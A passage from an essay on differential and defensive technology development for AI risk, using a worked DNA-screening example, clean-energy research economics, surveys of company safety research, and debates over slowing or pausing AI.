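Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider audience in late November 2023 with his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his version d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that technologies should favour defence over attack without giving central authorities more power.

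That second condition matters in practice. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it makes rules easier to enforce. Buterin would reject most surveillance because he thinks the central authority is often the source of the danger.

### Useful tools and protective tools

An algebra tutor fits none of the four kinds, and neither does a tool that warns a clinical officer about a wrong prescription. Both may do a lot of good, but neither protects people against an AI-designed virus. Either could in theory be a substitute, if it ran on a small specialized model and people used it instead of a general one. In practice, most of these tools run on general models, so they increase demand for them.

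Tools for biosecurity, cyber defence or AI oversight may reduce the risks of advanced AI. Sandberg's clearest example of developing protective technology first is from quantum computing. Quantum computers may one day break nearly all current encryption, so government agencies and companies are racing to finish new encryption before that happens.

Some health tools could also be protective. Uganda's disease-reporting system, mTrac, exists to serve ordinary patients, but a network like that might also detect the first cases of an engineered disease. Buterin argues that such overlaps are common, citing cheap medical imaging, which could help with both cancer and the after-effects of a pandemic. An overlap is a good reason to count protection among a health tool's benefits, but it doesn't justify calling every health tool protective.

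A funder may find narrow tools easier to judge than general ones. Sandberg concludes that differential development works best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, and worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. By that standard, the effect of better DNA screening is fairly clear, but nobody should be very confident about whether a better language model makes the world safer.

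### A worked example

Money for applied AI mostly pays for turning an existing capability into something people use. It can therefore shorten the delay between the two.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 an AI model can recognize dangerous DNA sequences, even ones that aren't on any list. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA could use this ability to refuse dangerous orders. Without extra funding, developers need until the start of 2031 to build a screening tool, test it and persuade the companies to adopt it. That is also when AI becomes able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, so the protective tool has no lead.

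Now suppose a fund pays for development and testing, and the sellers adopt the tool at the start of 2029. Part of the money goes in fees to the company whose general model the tool runs on. The company spends its profit on research, which brings the hazardous capability forward by half a year, to the middle of 2030. The protective lead is now a year and a half, the two years saved minus the half year lost.

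The result depends on each of these assumptions.

| Case | Protective tool in use | Hazardous capability | Protective lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra funding | Start of 2031 | Start of 2031 | None |
| Fund pays for the DNA screen | Start of 2029 | Mid-2030 | 1.5 years |
| Fund pays for an algebra tutor instead | Start of 2031 | Mid-2030 | −0.5 years |
| Sellers are slow, and funding saves only three months | October 2030 | Mid-2030 | −0.25 years |
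| Sales finance so much research that the hazard comes two years sooner | Start of 2029 | Start of 2029 | None |
| Attackers learn from the screen, and the hazard comes three years sooner | Start of 2029 | Start of 2028 | −1 year |

The tutor is the most important case. It brings the same fees to the model company but does nothing for the DNA sellers, so the world is slightly less protected than if nobody had funded anything. That isn't a reason to refuse to fund the tutor, which may be worth far more than half a year of lead, but its supporters can't claim that lead as one of its benefits.

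A protective technology that arrives early also has to be adopted widely enough to work. If sellers of half the world's made-to-order DNA adopt the screen in 2029 and the rest wait until 2031, an attacker will order from the rest.

### How much applied sales speed up general research

A social project would probably bring the hazardous capability forward by much less than the half year in the example. Suppose the capability needs a fixed amount of research, equal to four years of spending at the 2027 rate. Companies would have to spend 14% more each year to finish in three and a half years (4 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.14). They would have to spend twice as much each year to finish in two years, which would cancel the whole gain from the DNA screen.

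Donors spend far less than those sums. If they spent $1 billion a year on applied tools and a fifth of it went to model companies, those companies would receive $200 million, or 2.5% of the roughly $8 billion that OpenAI alone spent on research computing in 2025. If research across the industry rose by 2.5%, the hazard would arrive about five weeks sooner. This is an overestimate, because $200 million is a smaller share of the whole industry's research spending, some of the fees would pay for running the models, and doubling a research budget rarely doubles the speed of progress.

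People who fear that applied success speeds up the race between AI companies are right to worry about popular commercial products, since commercial customers already pay OpenAI and Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year. A few dozen trials in schools and clinics matter far less and give them little reason for concern.

Applied success could also have an indirect effect by encouraging investors. If they put 1% more into AI companies as a result, the increase would be about $3.4 billion at 2025 levels, or 17 times the fees in the example. But even 1% seems high, because investors have better evidence of demand, such as the companies' sales, than a successful tutoring trial.

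All of this assumes that the applied money is new. If a tenth of the money for general research moved to applied work, the remaining nine tenths would take about 4.4 years to reach the hazardous capability, a delay of five months. The shift would also delay the capabilities that later protective tools will need, since general research produces those too. Acemoglu cites evidence from Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde that fundamental research creates more knowledge spillovers than applied research. Such a shift would be hard to arrange, because companies pay for most general research and a public agency can't move their budgets.

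### What clean energy suggests about redirecting research

Governments have tried for years to move research from fossil fuels to clean energy, so economists know more about redirection there than in AI. Donald (2023), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, modelled American transport and electricity generation, using patent citations to measure how much research on each technology builds on research on the others. With a carbon price of $51 a ton and a 30% subsidy for clean research, clean technology in the model eventually becomes more than twice as prevalent, but half of the change takes 121 years in transport and 127 in electricity.

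At that rate, about 2% of the change would happen in a four-year window like the one in the example. AI research surely changes direction faster than the car industry, but the estimate is still a good reason to expect that, when a deadline is near, speeding up a particular protective tool will achieve more than redirecting a whole field.

New technologies often draw on the ones they are meant to replace. Tesla's engineers made their first prototype by taking the engine out of a petrol car, and the inventors of the modern solar cell used what semiconductor researchers knew about silicon. A protective AI tool built on a general model benefits in the same way. This borrowing helps a lagging technology catch up, which is why Donald finds that clean technology can advance at all, but it also keeps the technology from getting very far ahead.

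Research on clean technologies contributes little to other fields in return. When polluters pay the full cost of their emissions, the best policy in the model gives clean transport only 39.8%, and clean electricity 59.8%, of the research subsidy that every technology would get if none benefited from research on the others. Protective AI tools may be similar, since research on a DNA screen probably helps other fields very little. The case for subsidizing the screen is that it prevents harm and that the people who create the risk don't pay for it.

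Donald also calculates that if polluters pay only a tenth of the full cost, somewhat larger subsidies for clean research make up for most of the loss. If they pay nothing, a planner who wants to end emissions has to stop dirty research altogether and give up everything other fields would have learned from it, which is a far greater loss.

For AI, legal liability could serve the same purpose as the carbon price. Buterin would start with liability for users, and sees a case for including the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and causes a catastrophe, to give them a strong reason to secure it. If Donald's result carries over to AI, even weak liability combined with funding for protective tools could do much better than funding alone. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, because the damage from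 a language model is harder to estimate than the damage from a ton of carbon.

### What companies will pay for themselves

A donor who wants to improve the order in which technologies arrive should avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. Banks, for example, will pay for software that finds flaws in their own systems. But a DNA seller gains little from refusing dangerous orders, since nearly all the benefit goes to the public.

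AI companies also do safety research for business reasons. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) write in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that it can protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation and make its products more useful. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

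| Topic | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Interpreting what happens inside a model | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study them | 1% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0% |
| Limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do | 0% |

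The largest topic, training on human feedback, also has the clearest commercial value. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and it did make models better behaved. It is hard to classify because it also made chatbots more helpful to customers and easier to sell. Work on interactions between AI systems has no such immediate commercial value, and Delaney and colleagues expected it to progress slowly without money from governments, charities or universities.

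The count is old and leaves out research that companies kept private, so it is a poor guide to what they study now, though the incentives probably still apply.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate areas of AI reliability and security research from a list of 105. The 53 who replied judged how much each area could reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and whether spending $10 million on it over two years would bring significant progress. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities, and research on interactions between AI systems ranked consistently high. The companies had published nine papers on testing for dangerous capabilities and none on interactions between AI systems.

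All but one of the experts named at least one area as both important and tractable, but the organizers had mostly invited people who had published in these areas, and about 90% of those invited didn't reply. The top-ranked area, predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, got its score from three or four people. The survey is more useful as a list of candidate areas than as a ranking.

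Putting $10 million into each of the 105 areas would cost $1.05 billion over two years. That is $525 million a year, about a fifteenth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2025. The experts rated eight areas as highly important but too hard for $10 million, including security engineering to protect models from theft.

No reliable current total seems to exist for spending on defensive and safety research, so nobody can say how much of that $525 million donors already provide. One large new source is the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme, though the foundation's headline commitment combines it with research on curing diseases. The foundation's wealth comes from OpenAI, so in this case success in developing general capabilities funds protective work.

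### How fast to go

Funding can lengthen the protective lead by making the protective tool arrive sooner. Delaying the hazard would also lengthen it, but economists and philosophers disagree about when delay is wise.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a technology that would raise growth in many industries but might cause a disaster. Society learns over time whether the danger is real, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If a more productive technology would do more damage in a disaster, faster progress can justify slower adoption. Companies that don't bear all the damage adopt too quickly. Applying the same rule to every industry helps but generally isn't enough, so a government might sensibly allow AI in schools before power stations.

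*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues for expanding a technology slowly, so that people have time to learn about its harms and reduce them, which may be harder once everyone uses it. A funder who wants an AI tutor in every school within two years would be going against this advice, though a phased rollout would partly reconcile the two.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. In a simple example, AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual chance of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they now consume in a year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, people should run AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a standard alternative in which extra income loses its value faster, they should stop after four or five years, at a risk of about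 4%. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because they are then weighing lives against lives.

The example strengthens the case for AI in medicine relative to AI that only raises incomes. But this case depends heavily on an assumption about satisfaction that economists can't settle by experiment.

Bostrom gave a different reason for speed in 2002. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be dangerous whenever it came, but that getting it early would help with other dangers, such as self-replicating machines built from individual molecules. On this view, research on general capabilities is itself a kind of differential development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that superintelligence could make things worse by helping attackers more than defenders. He suspects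 few people would now call work on superintelligence differential development, though he has come to think that using superintelligence for defence may be essential.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates risks that recur every year, such as an asteroid strike, from the one-time risk of introducing a new technology. It treats advanced AI as probably the largest one-time risk, so an extra year of preparation might be worthwhile even if other dangerous technologies still arrived on schedule. A delay of centuries would probably be a mistake, because people would face those other technologies without AI's help.

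Slowing down can also backfire over short periods. Suppose a dangerous phase of AI development lasts 10 months, with a 2% chance of catastrophe each month. The total risk is about 18%. If regulators halve the monthly risk but stretch the phase to 30 months, the total rises to 26%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds this effect in a much fuller model, in which a regulator slows development enough to keep the danger at any moment below a limit. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the main estimate assumes, the limit raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. The comparison depends partly on how the model counts risk, but funders can still conclude that delay is worth much more when safety research is productive during it.

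Buterin accepts that speeding up defence may not be enough. The criticism he found most compelling came from people who expect human-level AI within about three years and superintelligence about three years after that, which leaves little time to build defences. If liability proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One way to do this would be to fit industrial AI chips with a device that stops them unless several international bodies approve their use every week.

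In the worked example, a one-year pause would give every protective tool an extra year's lead, while the fund's money would help only the DNA screen. But the pause needs international agreement, whereas one willing donor could fund the screen. More generally, Sandberg argues that a ban fails if a single country or company ignores it, while a protective project can go ahead even if most funders wrongly turn it down.

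### Telling defence from offence

The approach assumes that people can tell in advance which technologies reduce risk. Nielsen doubts this, and reports that well-informed people often disagree about whether a technology is defensive or offensive, and each side thinks the answer is obvious. A shield against nuclear missiles could help a country defend itself, but a country that felt safe behind one might be more willing to strike first. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with advanced AI, or help companies and governments control people. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who vaccinates their own side first.

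People have also been poor at predicting how research will be used. Research by the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch led to both synthetic fertilizer and more powerful explosives. Sandberg describes how Soviet officials in the 1960s saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and let him publish it. American engineers translated the work and used it to design stealth bombers.

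Waiting for better evidence also has risks. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the historian of science David Collingridge argued that people understand a new technology's harms too poorly to control it. By the time they understand the harms, control is usually much harder.

The problem is less severe for some tools than others. Nielsen accepts that fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk, and that the category works reasonably well for existing technology. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. A DNA screen meets most of these conditions, although its developers would have to keep attackers from using it to check their own designs.

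Nielsen recommends that independent people from different backgrounds regularly reassess whether a project still reduces risk. Before each larger grant, a fund that pays in stages could ask outside experts whether the tool has begun to help attackers.
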